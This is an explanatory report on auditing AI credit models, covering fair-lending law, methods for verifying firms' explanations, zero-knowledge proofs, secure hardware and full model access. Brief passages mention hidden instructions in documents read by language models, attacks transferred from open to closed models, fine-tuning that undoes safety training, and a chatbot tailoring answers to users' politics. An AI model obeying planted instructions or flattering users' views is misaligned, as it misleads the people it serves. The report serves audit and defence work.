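When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ reduces the disparity but makes the model somewhat less accurate, so the lender can choose among models with different trade-offs. One company tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using protected traits, then had a separate compliance team compare the resulting models.

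Dropping the suspect inputs barely reduced the disparities and made the models markedly less accurate. The automated searches did significantly better, and their results held on a second set of data with a different mix of applicants. The best method depended on the type of model and the measure of disparity. Blattner and colleagues caution that they did not test every approach. Dropping inputs is unlikely to work better in newer models with even more inputs.

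The failure probably occurs because a model with hundreds of inputs can reconstruct a missing one from the rest. The invented lender might delete the postcode but keep a field for the applicant's nearest branch. If that field shows one of the same two branches for 180 of the 200 harmed applicants, the retrained model could learn to refuse applicants near those branches. The disparity would fall only from 20 points to 18, and accuracy would also fall if the model refused good customers from neighbouring areas.

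Explaining a disparity is a different task from removing it. The examiner used the four artifacts to trace the disparity to the postcode, but she can't use them to determine how the lender's model would behave if retrained without it, or whether a fairer model exists that doesn't lose too much accuracy. Answering those questions requires retraining with the lender's data and code, so even a copy of the model's weights would not be enough. She can, however, require the lender to search for alternatives and report the accuracy and disparity of each one it finds.

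### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Until 21 July 2026, that search had a direct legal purpose in consumer credit. The old official comment said that a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be illegal even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful alternative would have met that need about as well.

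In its new rule, the CFPB deleted this "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not provide for it. Under the new comment, a lender breaks the law by using a neutral criterion only if the criterion serves as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people because of that trait.

Whether the invented lender has broken the law now depends largely on how the postcodes got into the model. If a manager listed them to keep group A out, it has, as before. If a training algorithm picked them out of several hundred inputs and nobody noticed who lived there, it probably hasn't, on the CFPB's reading. None of the four artifacts records intent, so the examiner would have to look at e-mails, meeting notes and earlier versions of the model, and ask what the lender did once it learned of the disparity.

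The disparity may still have some value as evidence. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone can't establish intentional discrimination, but the agency left the question to the courts.

### The dispute over disparate impact

The legal argument over disparate impact is mostly about the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action, as the Fair Housing Act does with "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB finds no such language in ECOA. The Federal Reserve based its original 1977 effects test on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB considers too weak to override the text.

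Opponents reply that *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, used the phrase "on the basis of" three years before Congress passed ECOA. This argument seems to be one of their weaker ones, because the *Griggs* opinion used that phrase and "because of" interchangeably. They have a stronger argument in section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in home loans without mentioning effects, but which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that section 805 also contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, whereas ECOA's exemptions all concern conduct that would otherwise count as intentional discrimination.

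ECOA's clause on punitive damages tells courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional". The CFPB's opponents take this to mean that some violations are unintentional, while the CFPB thinks it refers to degrees of intent. A 1976 Senate report is harder for the CFPB to answer, since it said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The report's influence depends on how much weight a judge gives to legislative history, and the current Supreme Court gives it little.

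Precedent doesn't settle the matter either. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and two more have assumed that such claims are available. Neither of the two that accepted them analysed the statute's text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

Consumer advocates and state attorneys general also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision, and the postcode example supports them. The CFPB responds that proxies and pretexts remain illegal, and that liability for outcomes burdens AI developers and could hold back models that would widen access to credit. In any case, it says, Congress made the choice. It also worries that lenders will balance approvals by race to avoid lawsuits, which could violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Opponents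 note that the CFPB's proposal gave no example of a lender doing so.

This last worry affects which of the FinRegLab methods a lender might be willing to use. Including a measure of the racial gap in the training objective uses protected traits to build the model. Searching over inputs and settings and measuring disparities only afterwards looks safer under the new rule, though no court appears to have ruled on either approach.

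The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., in May. One of them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), is SolasAI, a software company that also took part in the FinRegLab study. The plaintiffs must first show that the rule directly interferes with their core activities, which Mayer Brown (2026) identifies as a common obstacle. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League's suit also challenges the rule's narrower ban on discouraging applicants and its limits on special credit programs.

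### Where outcomes still count

Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction as the CFPB. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The OCC removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair lending examinations (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

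Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) makes this point and warns lenders not to stop monitoring outcomes. New York and Illinois also have fair lending laws that courts and state agencies have read as covering disparate impact. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule.

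The Fair Housing Act also still allows claims based on unequal outcomes. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but they rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. Most unsecured personal loans fall outside the Act, but NCLC points out that it covers loans used to improve or maintain a home. Some of the invented lender's customers presumably borrow for home repairs, so its log should record the purpose of each loan to let an examiner test those loans separately.

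EU law has an equivalent called indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A 2004 directive applies the same idea to sex in the supply of goods and services. The AI Act will add a duty to examine the data behind high-risk systems, including credit scoring, for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The tests an examiner needs therefore depend on which law she is enforcing:

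| Law | What she has to find out | Most useful tests |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it | Whether the lender treated people differently because of a protected trait, directly or through a deliberate proxy | Flip test, matched pairs, comparison of overrides, records of how the lender chose its inputs |
| ECOA's notice requirement | Whether the stated reasons were the real ones | Reason codes compared with attributions and with approved applicants in the log |
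| Fair Housing Act and state laws such as New York's | Whether a neutral practice harms one group more, and whether the lender can justify it | Approval rates, targeted surrogate, repayment records, search for alternative models |
| EU equality directives | Whether a neutral criterion disadvantages one group, and whether it is appropriate and necessary | Approval rates, targeted surrogate, repayment records, search for alternative models |

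## Checking explanations that the firm itself produces

Most of the examiner's tests relied on something the invented lender had prepared, and the lender stands to lose if the results look bad. Researchers have shown that a firm can produce plausible but misleading explanations. A supervisor therefore needs to be able to check them without relying on the firm's good faith.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

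Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that an explanation chosen by an interested party cannot settle a dispute about a decision. They have in mind explanations of a single case, such as attributions and counterfactuals. Their argument has five premises:

1. A bank and the person it refused have opposing interests. The bank knows that she may use its explanation against it, so it has no incentive to reveal a flaw.
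2. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Only a true explanation serves these purposes.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, even for an expert who can look inside it.
4. The firm therefore picks from many plausible explanations. It controls the method, the method's settings, the comparison data and the model itself.
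5. An outsider has no principled ground for calling the firm's pick wrong.

If all five hold, the firm can always find an explanation that suits it, without stating anything false.

The experiments in the paper mostly support the fourth premise. On a dataset of German credit applicants with 20 inputs, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model built from many trees also worked for a logistic regression. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a model built from many trees agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for the two models. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of one trained on random labels. These examples use small datasets, and some concern one person, so they don't show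 how often explanations diverge this much. The low overlap between reputable tools in the FinRegLab study suggests that such divergence is common.

The premise that a lender has an incentive to mislead is weaker for a supervisor than for an applicant. Bordt and colleagues themselves observe that having to explain repeatedly gives someone a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation damages trust later. An applicant may deal with a lender only once, whereas an examiner returns, compares this year's explanations with last year's and can impose penalties. The incentive remains, though, because a lender with a serious problem may prefer the risk of discovery later to certain trouble now.

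The premise that no true explanation exists holds only for vague questions. "Why did the model refuse her?" has many defensible answers, but "How many points do her debts add under Shapley's rule, compared with this approved applicant?" has only one, which was 6 in the reason-code example. As with reason codes, a supervisor can fix the method, settings and comparison group in advance. Her choices may be no more correct than the firm's, but she has no stake in the result. She can't, however, stop a lender from deploying whichever of several equally accurate models has the best-looking explanations.

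Bordt and colleagues also argue that checking explanations makes them redundant, because an examiner has to query the model to see whether an explanation matches it, and with that access she might as well test its decisions directly. This is good advice for measuring disparities. Their claim that explanations are then "useless" seems too strong, because an examiner can use explanations to decide where to look. In the XAudit experiments on decision trees, explanations greatly reduced the number of queries needed, although this assumed truthful answers. Under Regulation B, the stated reason is itself something to check, because a lender that gives a false reason breaks the rule even if the refusal was justified. Testing decisions alone would not reveal this violation.

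### Comparing explanations with decisions

Sometimes a supervisor has a sample of decisions and their explanations but can't run queries. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much she can verify from these.

They treat a local explanation as a pair: a region *R* around the applicant's file, and a simple rule *g* that is supposed to match the model *f* inside the region. An explanation might state, for instance, that the model refuses everyone who spends over 40% of income on debts and has missed at least two payments. The region is the set of people who fit the description, and the rule is "refuse". The explanation's local loss is the share of those people for whom it is wrong:

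local loss = Pr[ *g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′), given that *x*′ is in *R* ]

where *x*′ is a randomly drawn applicant. The auditor sets a tolerance γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to the average loss because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

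To test an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. The difficulty therefore depends on λ, the smallest share of applicants that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can fail if the number of files is no more than

*c*₀ ÷ [ ε × λ^(1 − *c*₁ε) ]

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants and ε is the larger of two error allowances, one for the tolerance γ and one for the estimated share. When ε is small, this is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ λ, so explanations that cover a tenth as many people take about ten times as many files to check. With this few files, whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. This is a worst case, but it matters here because the firm under examination chooses the explanations.

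They also describe a simple procedure that works with enough data. It sets some files aside, finds which of the remaining files fall inside each explanation's region, and counts the mismatches. Suppose the examiner wants to estimate, to within 10 points and with 95% confidence, how many explanations are wrong for more than 10% of the people they cover, and doesn't mind how the procedure classifies borderline cases between 5% and 15%. The constants in the proof then give the last column of this table:

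| Share of applicants that each explanation covers | Other applicants in the region, out of 10,000 | Chance of seeing no mismatch if the explanation is wrong for 10% of them | Files that guarantee a good estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | Almost zero | 400,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.003% | 3.7 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | 35% | 37 million |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 365 million |

The guarantee is conservative, and an examiner would often need far fewer files than it requires. The third column is a better guide to what the hypothetical lender's 10,000 applications can show about one explanation. An examiner using them would almost certainly detect a bad explanation at 1% coverage but would nearly always miss one at 0.01%.

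Real explanations may each cover very few people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three nested spheres and the model's decision depends on which sphere a point is on. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of inputs. That is 1 in 19,683 with 10 inputs and about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20. The example shows that coverage can be this small, but credit files don't lie on spheres, so it doesn't show how small coverage usually is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors, which are built to cover as many cases as possible, can be checked on data with few inputs.

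Even with plenty of data, the framework has two limits. It can't check SHAP values, because they come with no region or rule that would yield a prediction about other applicants to compare with the log. An explanation that passes can still mislead in other ways, such as by leaving out the fact that mattered.

A supervisor can make checking feasible by asking for explanations that cover more people. She might require each explanation to state which applicants it covers and to include at least 1% of the quarter's applicants. In the two-fact model, the lender might explain an approval by saying that the model approves people with no missed payments. That rule covers 8,000 applicants, and the log shows that 200 of them were refused, so she would find the contradiction without running any queries. Broader explanations are less precise, but the supervisor can see how imprecise they are.

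With query access, the supervisor can create files inside the region instead of waiting for applicants to fall into it. If an explanation is wrong for 10% of such files, testing 29 random ones gives her a 95% chance of finding a mismatch, however few real applicants the region contains. The files have to resemble real ones, or the firm can fairly object that the mismatches concern people who don't exist. She can also use queries to search for contradictions between explanations. Le Merrer and colleagues describe audits that look for "incoherent pairs", conflicting explanations that can't both be honest. A single applicant could hardly collect enough explanations to find such a pair, but a supervisor can demand all 2,200 from the quarter.

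### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography lets a supervisor check a firm's claims about its model without seeing the weights or querying the model. The firm first publishes a commitment to the model. Later it proves that a particular decision, explanation or fairness figure came from that same model.

A firm can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a supervisor that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing anything about the numbers beyond what the statement implies. An honest firm can always produce a proof that the supervisor will accept, while a firm whose statement is false has a negligible chance of doing so. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of such proofs for audits partly to Joshua Kroll's 2015 Princeton doctoral thesis, *Accountable algorithms*.

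Take the toy credit model, and suppose the lender has committed to its three weights. It wants to prove that they give *z* = −2.0 for an applicant who spends 20% of her income on debts and has missed one payment. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the lender multiplies the weights and the inputs by 10, and the calculation becomes

(−30 × 10) + (25 × 2) + (5 × 10) = −200

which is *z* multiplied by 100. The supervisor sees the inputs, the result and the commitment. The lender keeps −30, 25 and 5 to itself and proves that it knows three numbers that match the commitment and satisfy the equation. Turning *z* into a chance of default involves an exponential, which proof systems handle badly. The usual solution is a public table of inputs and outputs, with a proof that the hidden pair appears in it.

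Large models need a huge number of such steps, and proving a step takes far more work than performing it. Where they can, designers therefore prove that an answer is right instead of proving the whole calculation. For example, to show that *a* divided by *c* rounds down to *b*, the firm proves only that *a* = *b* × *c* + *r* for some remainder *r* between 0 and *c* − 1.

Although the proof reveals nothing about the weights, the answers might, because anyone who learned *z* for a few well-chosen applicants could solve for the toy model's three weights.

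### Proving where an explanation came from

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) responds directly to Bordt and colleagues. Its system proves that the firm computed a LIME explanation correctly from a model it committed to in advance. The settings are either public or committed too, so the firm can't adjust them for individual applicants.

LIME also needs randomly altered files, and a firm could keep drawing new ones until the explanation looked good. ExpProof prevents this by generating the files from the sum of two random numbers. The firm commits to one number in advance, and the person checking the explanation sends the other with the request, so neither side can steer the result. The firm then proves that it altered the files as agreed, that the model it committed to scored them, and that the fitted rule is close to the best possible.

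Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, two of them about credit. All the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models had five or six decision trees. For the networks, a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check. At that speed, the invented lender would need about 55 hours to prove the explanations for all 2,200 refusals one after another, if its model were equally small. Another version took nearly five minutes per proof. It explains the nearest point on the decision boundary, which can be more informative for applicants far from the threshold.

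This answers part of the conflict-of-interest argument, because the firm can no longer change the method or the model after seeing the case. But the proof shows only that the firm ran LIME correctly, and LIME did poorly in the FinRegLab tests on complex models. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof does not show the firm built the committed model in good faith.

### Proving fairness figures

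*FairProof*, OATH and PANDA, three systems from 2024 to 2026, prove statements about fairness or consistency instead of explanations.

*FairProof* (2024) proves how fairly a neural network treats people whose files are similar to one applicant's, including people who differ from her in a protected trait. This resembles the flip test, but it covers every file within the stated distance instead of a sample. The method checks every combination of active and inactive units in the network, so the computation grows exponentially with the network's size. The published version handles networks with about 130 parameters (weights and similar learned numbers).

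Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, prove a statement about groups: the approval rates of two groups differ by no more than a public limit. The invented lender could prove that its gap is at most 20 points, but not that it is at most 19. Their system works in three phases:

1. The firm commits to its model and proves that the gap is within the limit on a dataset of its choice.
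2. The firm answers real applicants. Each applicant gets a signed decision and sends the auditor a fingerprint of her file and the outcome.
3. The firm proves to the auditor that the gap is also within the limit for the real applicants. A random check of a limited number of decisions makes it very likely that nearly all of them came from the committed model.

The third phase exposes a firm that chose a flattering dataset at the start. The applicants' fingerprints prevent the firm from rewriting their files afterwards. Most of the computing time goes to the later audit, so an applicant waits only about 0.23 seconds. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the audit averaged 9.7 seconds per decision. At that rate, auditing the invented lender's decisions for the quarter would take about 27 hours.

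OATH would need changes before an American lender could use it. It reduces the gap between groups by setting a separate threshold for each, which clearly treats applicants differently because of a protected trait. A single threshold should work with the same proofs. The proof also needs each applicant's group, which the lender would usually have to infer, and any errors in that inference will carry over into the proof.

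*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presented PANDA, the newest of the three, in August. PANDA proves that no small change to a particular file would change the model's decision, a property called local robustness. For the invented lender, that would be useful evidence of consistency. The firm computes upper and lower limits on every value inside the network, layer by layer, for all files close to the original. The proof succeeds if the decision stays the same even in the worst case within those limits. The firm searches for good limits outside the proof, which only has to show that they are valid. For the curved functions that some networks use, this means checking four points per unit.

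On a single processor core, PANDA proved robustness for networks with 2.9 million parameters in about four to six minutes each and checked the proofs in 10 to 14 seconds. Without privacy, the same calculation takes less than half a second. The measured version left out the final steps that make the proofs fully zero-knowledge, but Zhong and colleagues expect those steps to add only modestly to the time. Their proofs cover a rounded copy of the model, as is normal in this field, and their experiments found that rounding made little difference. Because the limits are conservative, some robust decisions don't pass, so a failed proof is not evidence of a problem.

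### Proving training and other calculations

ZkAudit, built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, is the most general of these systems. The firm commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. Anyone can then ask the firm to compute an agreed function of the data and weights, and the firm returns the answer with a proof. A supervisor could ask for the share of each group's decisions on which a surrogate matches the model.

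Training takes the most computation to prove. One training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds to prove, depending on the numerical precision, and about a hundredth of a second to check. Estimating where a film ranked in a recommendation system cost $0.42 to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 to within 1 point. An audit that retrained the system under different conditions cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of a large American company, but the models they audited were much simpler than such a company.

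The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the earlier ones, and it often involves randomness. The survey also describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a firm trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint, without revealing the tree or the data. In early work on language models, *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) defines a proof that a model's committed weights achieve a claimed score on a public set of texts. A supervisor could use that proof to check a reported test result, but not the reasons for a refusal.

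The systems compare as follows:

| System | What the proof covers | Size of model tested | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairProof* | Fair treatment of people near one applicant | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per applicant, as measured by Franzese and colleagues |
| ZkAudit | Training, then any agreed calculation | Small image classifiers and a recommendation system | 3 to 328 seconds per training step on one example |
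| OATH | A limit on the gap between two groups | Up to 42.5 million parameters | Up to 9.7 seconds per decision, on average |
| ExpProof | A LIME explanation of one decision | Two layers of 16 units; five or six trees | Up to 1.5 minutes for standard LIME on the networks |
| PANDA | No small change to one file alters the decision | Up to 2.9 million parameters | Up to about 6 minutes per file |

The sizes suggest that proofs are already practical for many conventional credit models, at least for spot checks. Most of these proof systems keep the model's weights secret but reveal its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect). Zhong and colleagues note that a firm can disguise the architecture by adding dummy layers.

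### Secure hardware

A firm can also run its model on a chip that can certify which software it is running. Such chips contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using them in public agencies where language models help score grant applications. An agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants don't tailor their applications to the model, but an appeal board needs to know that the agency applied the declared rules.

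The chip provides the evidence through remote attestation. Applied to the invented lender, it would work like this:

1. The lender and the supervisor agree on an approved version of the model and its software, and the supervisor keeps its fingerprint.
2. When the software starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The supervisor sends a fresh random number, so that the lender can't replay an old report.
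4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
5. The supervisor checks the signature, the fingerprint and the number.

For each case, Bicakci's design produces a signed and timestamped record that links the original application, the version the model read, the model and scoring rules, and the output. Applicants can hide instructions to the model in a document, so the system removes hidden content before the model reads the document and keeps a report of what it found. The original and the version the model read therefore need separate fingerprints. A lender that uses a language model to read bank statements would also face the problem of hidden instructions.

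Secure hardware can run much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can. Bicakci considers proofs prohibitively expensive for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and points out that Microsoft already offers language models on secure hardware. The price is a longer list of things to trust:

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor has to trust | Standard cryptographic assumptions, and software that states the calculation correctly | The chip's design, its manufacturer's keys, and the list of approved software |
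| What could undermine it | A flaw in the cryptography or in the proof software | A physical or software attack on the chip, or an outdated list |
| What the supervisor learns | That a stated calculation on committed numbers gave a stated result | That approved software was running and signed a stated result |
| Suitable models today | Small and medium-sized | Up to large language models |

Some proof systems, including one version of ZkAudit, also assume that whoever generated the shared random values they rely on then destroyed them. More than 75 parties helped generate the values that ZkAudit can use, and the system is secure if even one of them was honest.

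*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits where the auditor wants to trust only the cryptography and recheck the evidence later. It recommends proofs of a sample when decisions arrive in high volume, and secure hardware when both sides already trust the chip. An examiner who visits once a year and looks at a few hundred files is close to the first case, unless the lender uses a large language model to make decisions.

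### False inputs and a second model

Neither method verifies that the inputs were true. A lender that overstates an applicant's debts can produce a valid proof that the committed model refuses someone with debts that high, and a secure chip would sign the same result. Franzese and colleagues leave this problem to outside controls, such as the legal penalties for lying on a loan application. Those penalties deter applicants more than lenders, so the supervisor still has to check a sample of the inputs against outside records.

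The lender might also use a different model for its real decisions. It could commit to a model that ignores postcodes and give valid proofs of everything the supervisor asks about it, while sending actual applicants through the two-fact model. Attestation has the same weakness, because it shows that the approved software ran somewhere, but not that the lender's letters followed its output. Of the systems above, OATH deals with this most directly, because applicants send the auditor evidence of the decisions they received. It assumes that the lender doesn't collude with applicants or the auditor, and that nobody invents applicants.

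Even a proof about the right model with the right inputs covers only the statement being proved. The invented lender could truthfully prove that its surrogate has high overall fidelity and leave out how badly it fits group A. A firm that chooses which statements to prove still has a conflict of interest, so the supervisor should write them herself.

A supervisor can guard against the lender using a model other than the one it committed to by starting from the decision letters. She collects a random sample of letters from applicants or the mailing company, checks the files behind them, and requires a proof that the committed model gives each decision. If the model the lender actually uses disagrees with the committed model for 5% of applicants, a sample of 59 letters has a 95% chance of including at least one for which no valid proof exists.

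## Full access to the model: what it adds, what it costs and when it can be required

In every check described so far, the lender keeps the model and the supervisor learns only the answers to the questions it thinks to ask. With full access, the supervisor's staff can inspect the weights and code and run the model, either on the lender's machines or on a copy. Full access costs both sides more, and EU law treats access to source code as a last resort, so it helps to know which tests require full access.

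### Tests that go beyond the artifacts

Full access lets an examiner run as many tests as she likes on inputs she chooses, while query access limits her to fewer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and carries less risk than stronger access. But it can be slow, and the lender can see what she tests. Suppose the invented lender's model had 500 inputs, and the examiner wanted to change every possible pair of them on each of the quarter's 10,000 files. With 124,750 pairs, she would need about 1.25 billion runs. These would take 34 years through an interface that accepted 100,000 queries a day, or a day and a half on the lender's own machines at 10,000 files a second. The lender could also work out from her queries what she suspected and, if it was dishonest,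 answer her test files differently from real ones, which she could rule out completely only by running a copy of the model on her own machines.

With the weights, she can also search for failures instead of waiting to stumble on them. The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each input, giving how fast the score changes as that input rises. LIME's rules for the toy model gave roughly these slopes near each applicant. In a neural network with 500 inputs, someone who holds the weights can compute all 500 slopes for about the cost of a few ordinary runs. Someone with query access needs about 501 runs to estimate them. Suppose the examiner suspects that phone type matters for some unusual applicants. She looks for the file *x* that maximises

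the size of [ *f*(*x*, phone A) − *f*(*x*, phone B) ]

A supervisor with full access to the model can search for cases where phone type changes its output. She starts from a real file and computes the gradient of the difference in output between two phone types. She then shifts the other inputs slightly in the direction that widens the difference, and repeats both steps until the difference stops growing. If phone type affected only one file in a million, a million random queries would have a 37% chance of missing every such file.

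Gradients don't help with models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, because the scores of these models move in jumps and the slopes are zero almost everywhere. The examiner can instead have a program follow the branches and list every place where the model uses phone type. Both kinds of search need the weights, but she can run them on the lender's premises.

Reading a model can also prove that an input never affects the score, as when every weight attached to phone type is zero. Queries can't prove this, however many she runs, because the input might still matter for a file she hasn't tried. The overdraft field that every applicant left blank presents the same problem.

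Auditors rarely find anything so clean in larger networks. For language models, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests a substitute. An auditor who worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to suit users' politics could train a simple classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's internal values. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers that way. This test adds little for a lender with a known disparity. The invented lender's score is computed from the network's internal values and differs by group, so those values must carry some information about group, even if the model used only debts and missed payments.

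To find out whether a fairer model would be nearly as accurate, the supervisor's staff could retrain the model on the lender's premises, using its data and code. It would take them less work to let the lender search for alternatives and then rerun a few of the candidates as a check. If the lender uses a language model, the supervisor can also train it further to test whether its behaviour lasts. Casper and colleagues cite work in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, so a lender's model that treats groups alike today might not do so after its next update.

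Query access is usually enough to check the lender's explanations. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches need only the model's outputs, so the examiner can repeat them with her own baseline and settings. But queries don't show her the table the lender's code uses to turn attributions into the phrases on its notices. If that table turned "postcode" into "short credit history", the notices would be wrong even though the attributions were right. Anyone who read the table would notice the error within minutes, and the lender could hand it over without giving full access to the model.

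### The case that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues call query access "black-box" and unrestricted access to a model's workings "white-box". They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data, deployment details and the firm's own test results. They argue that an audit based on queries alone is too weak when the stakes are high.

The main argument is that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors try the ones that seem relevant to them and miss failures nobody anticipated. A firm that knows the tests can also correct the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries show only the combined behaviour of a system's parts. If the invented lender ran a fixed bankruptcy rule after its model, an examiner who saw a refusal couldn't tell whether the model or the rule had produced it. Even if she found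 a fault, she would know little about how to fix it.

Casper and colleagues also point out that many successful black-box attacks depend on access to some model's weights. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed language models by using the gradients of an open model, then tried them on the closed one. Google, however, told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

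Most of Casper and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, where a pattern of pixels or a string of nonsense text can trigger a failure that is hard to find. A credit model with a few hundred meaningful inputs leaves less room for such failures. In Liu and Yang's audit of clinical models, a language model found nearly all the planted flaws through queries alone, and having the weights barely improved its surrogates. This suggests that access to the weights adds less to queries in lending than in the cases that most worry Casper and colleagues. The planted flaws were large, however, so the audit doesn't show that queries would catch a subtle or deliberately hidden rule.

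Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access applies better here. Documents may record why a manager kept postcode as an input, and the lender's own tests may have found the disparity a year before the examiner arrived. She could not learn either of these things from the weights. Casper and colleagues also recommend that every audit report state what access the auditors had. This costs nothing and would stop a lender from presenting a few hundred queries as a full inspection.

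### Explanation as a substitute for disclosure

*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) makes the more political argument that debates about AI have replaced disclosure with communication while still calling it transparency. In the paper's terms, disclosure lets outsiders see the thing itself, while communication means that its owner describes it to them.

Their example from outside AI is the European Central Bank. Under pressure to be more open, the bank resisted releasing raw information and argued in its 2003 annual report that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. This let the bank keep control of what people learned. An AI firm that explains its own model has the same control, and a financial interest in what the explanation leaves out. Once regulators accept the explanation, opening the model starts to seem unnecessary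 and keeping it secret becomes normal.

Busuioc and colleagues argue that disclosing a model is useful even if most people can't understand it, because journalists, academics and campaigners can, and can raise concerns on the public's behalf. They also doubt the argument that models should be kept secret to stop people gaming them. Following Rudin, they say that if a credit score measures the right things, people who try to game it will end up improving their finances. By that reasoning, a lender whose model ignores debts under $500 should fix the model rather than keep the flaw secret.

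This is a strong case against letting firms disclose only explanations, but a weaker one for giving every supervisor full access to every model. Many of its examples concern public bodies, such as the Dutch tax authority, whose algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background in childcare benefit cases. Citizens have a stronger claim to inspect the algorithms their own government uses than those of a private lender. Busuioc and colleagues also accept that disclosure is only a first step, and that authorities short of staff will struggle to use what they receive. Their worry about secrecy does apply to supervisors, because outsiders can't tell whether an authority examined a model properly if confidentiality rules stop it from sharing what it finds.

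They were writing about a draft of the AI Act that gave affected people neither a way to complain to the authorities nor a right to an explanation, both of which are in the final Act.

### What full access costs

Firms' most common objection to full access is that their models could be stolen. A supervisor that collected models from a hundred lenders would be a far more attractive target than any one of them, because a single break-in could expose every model. In 2025 the OCC, a US bank supervisor, told Congress that intruders had got into staff e-mail accounts containing sensitive information about banks.

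Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard, none of which requires the weights to leave the firm:

- Technical: auditors send their programs to the firm's servers and get back results. In one version, they develop the programs on mock copies of the model and data, and the firm then runs them on the real ones.
- Physical: auditors work in a secure room at the firm. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors, examines nuclear facilities on site.
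- Legal: contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

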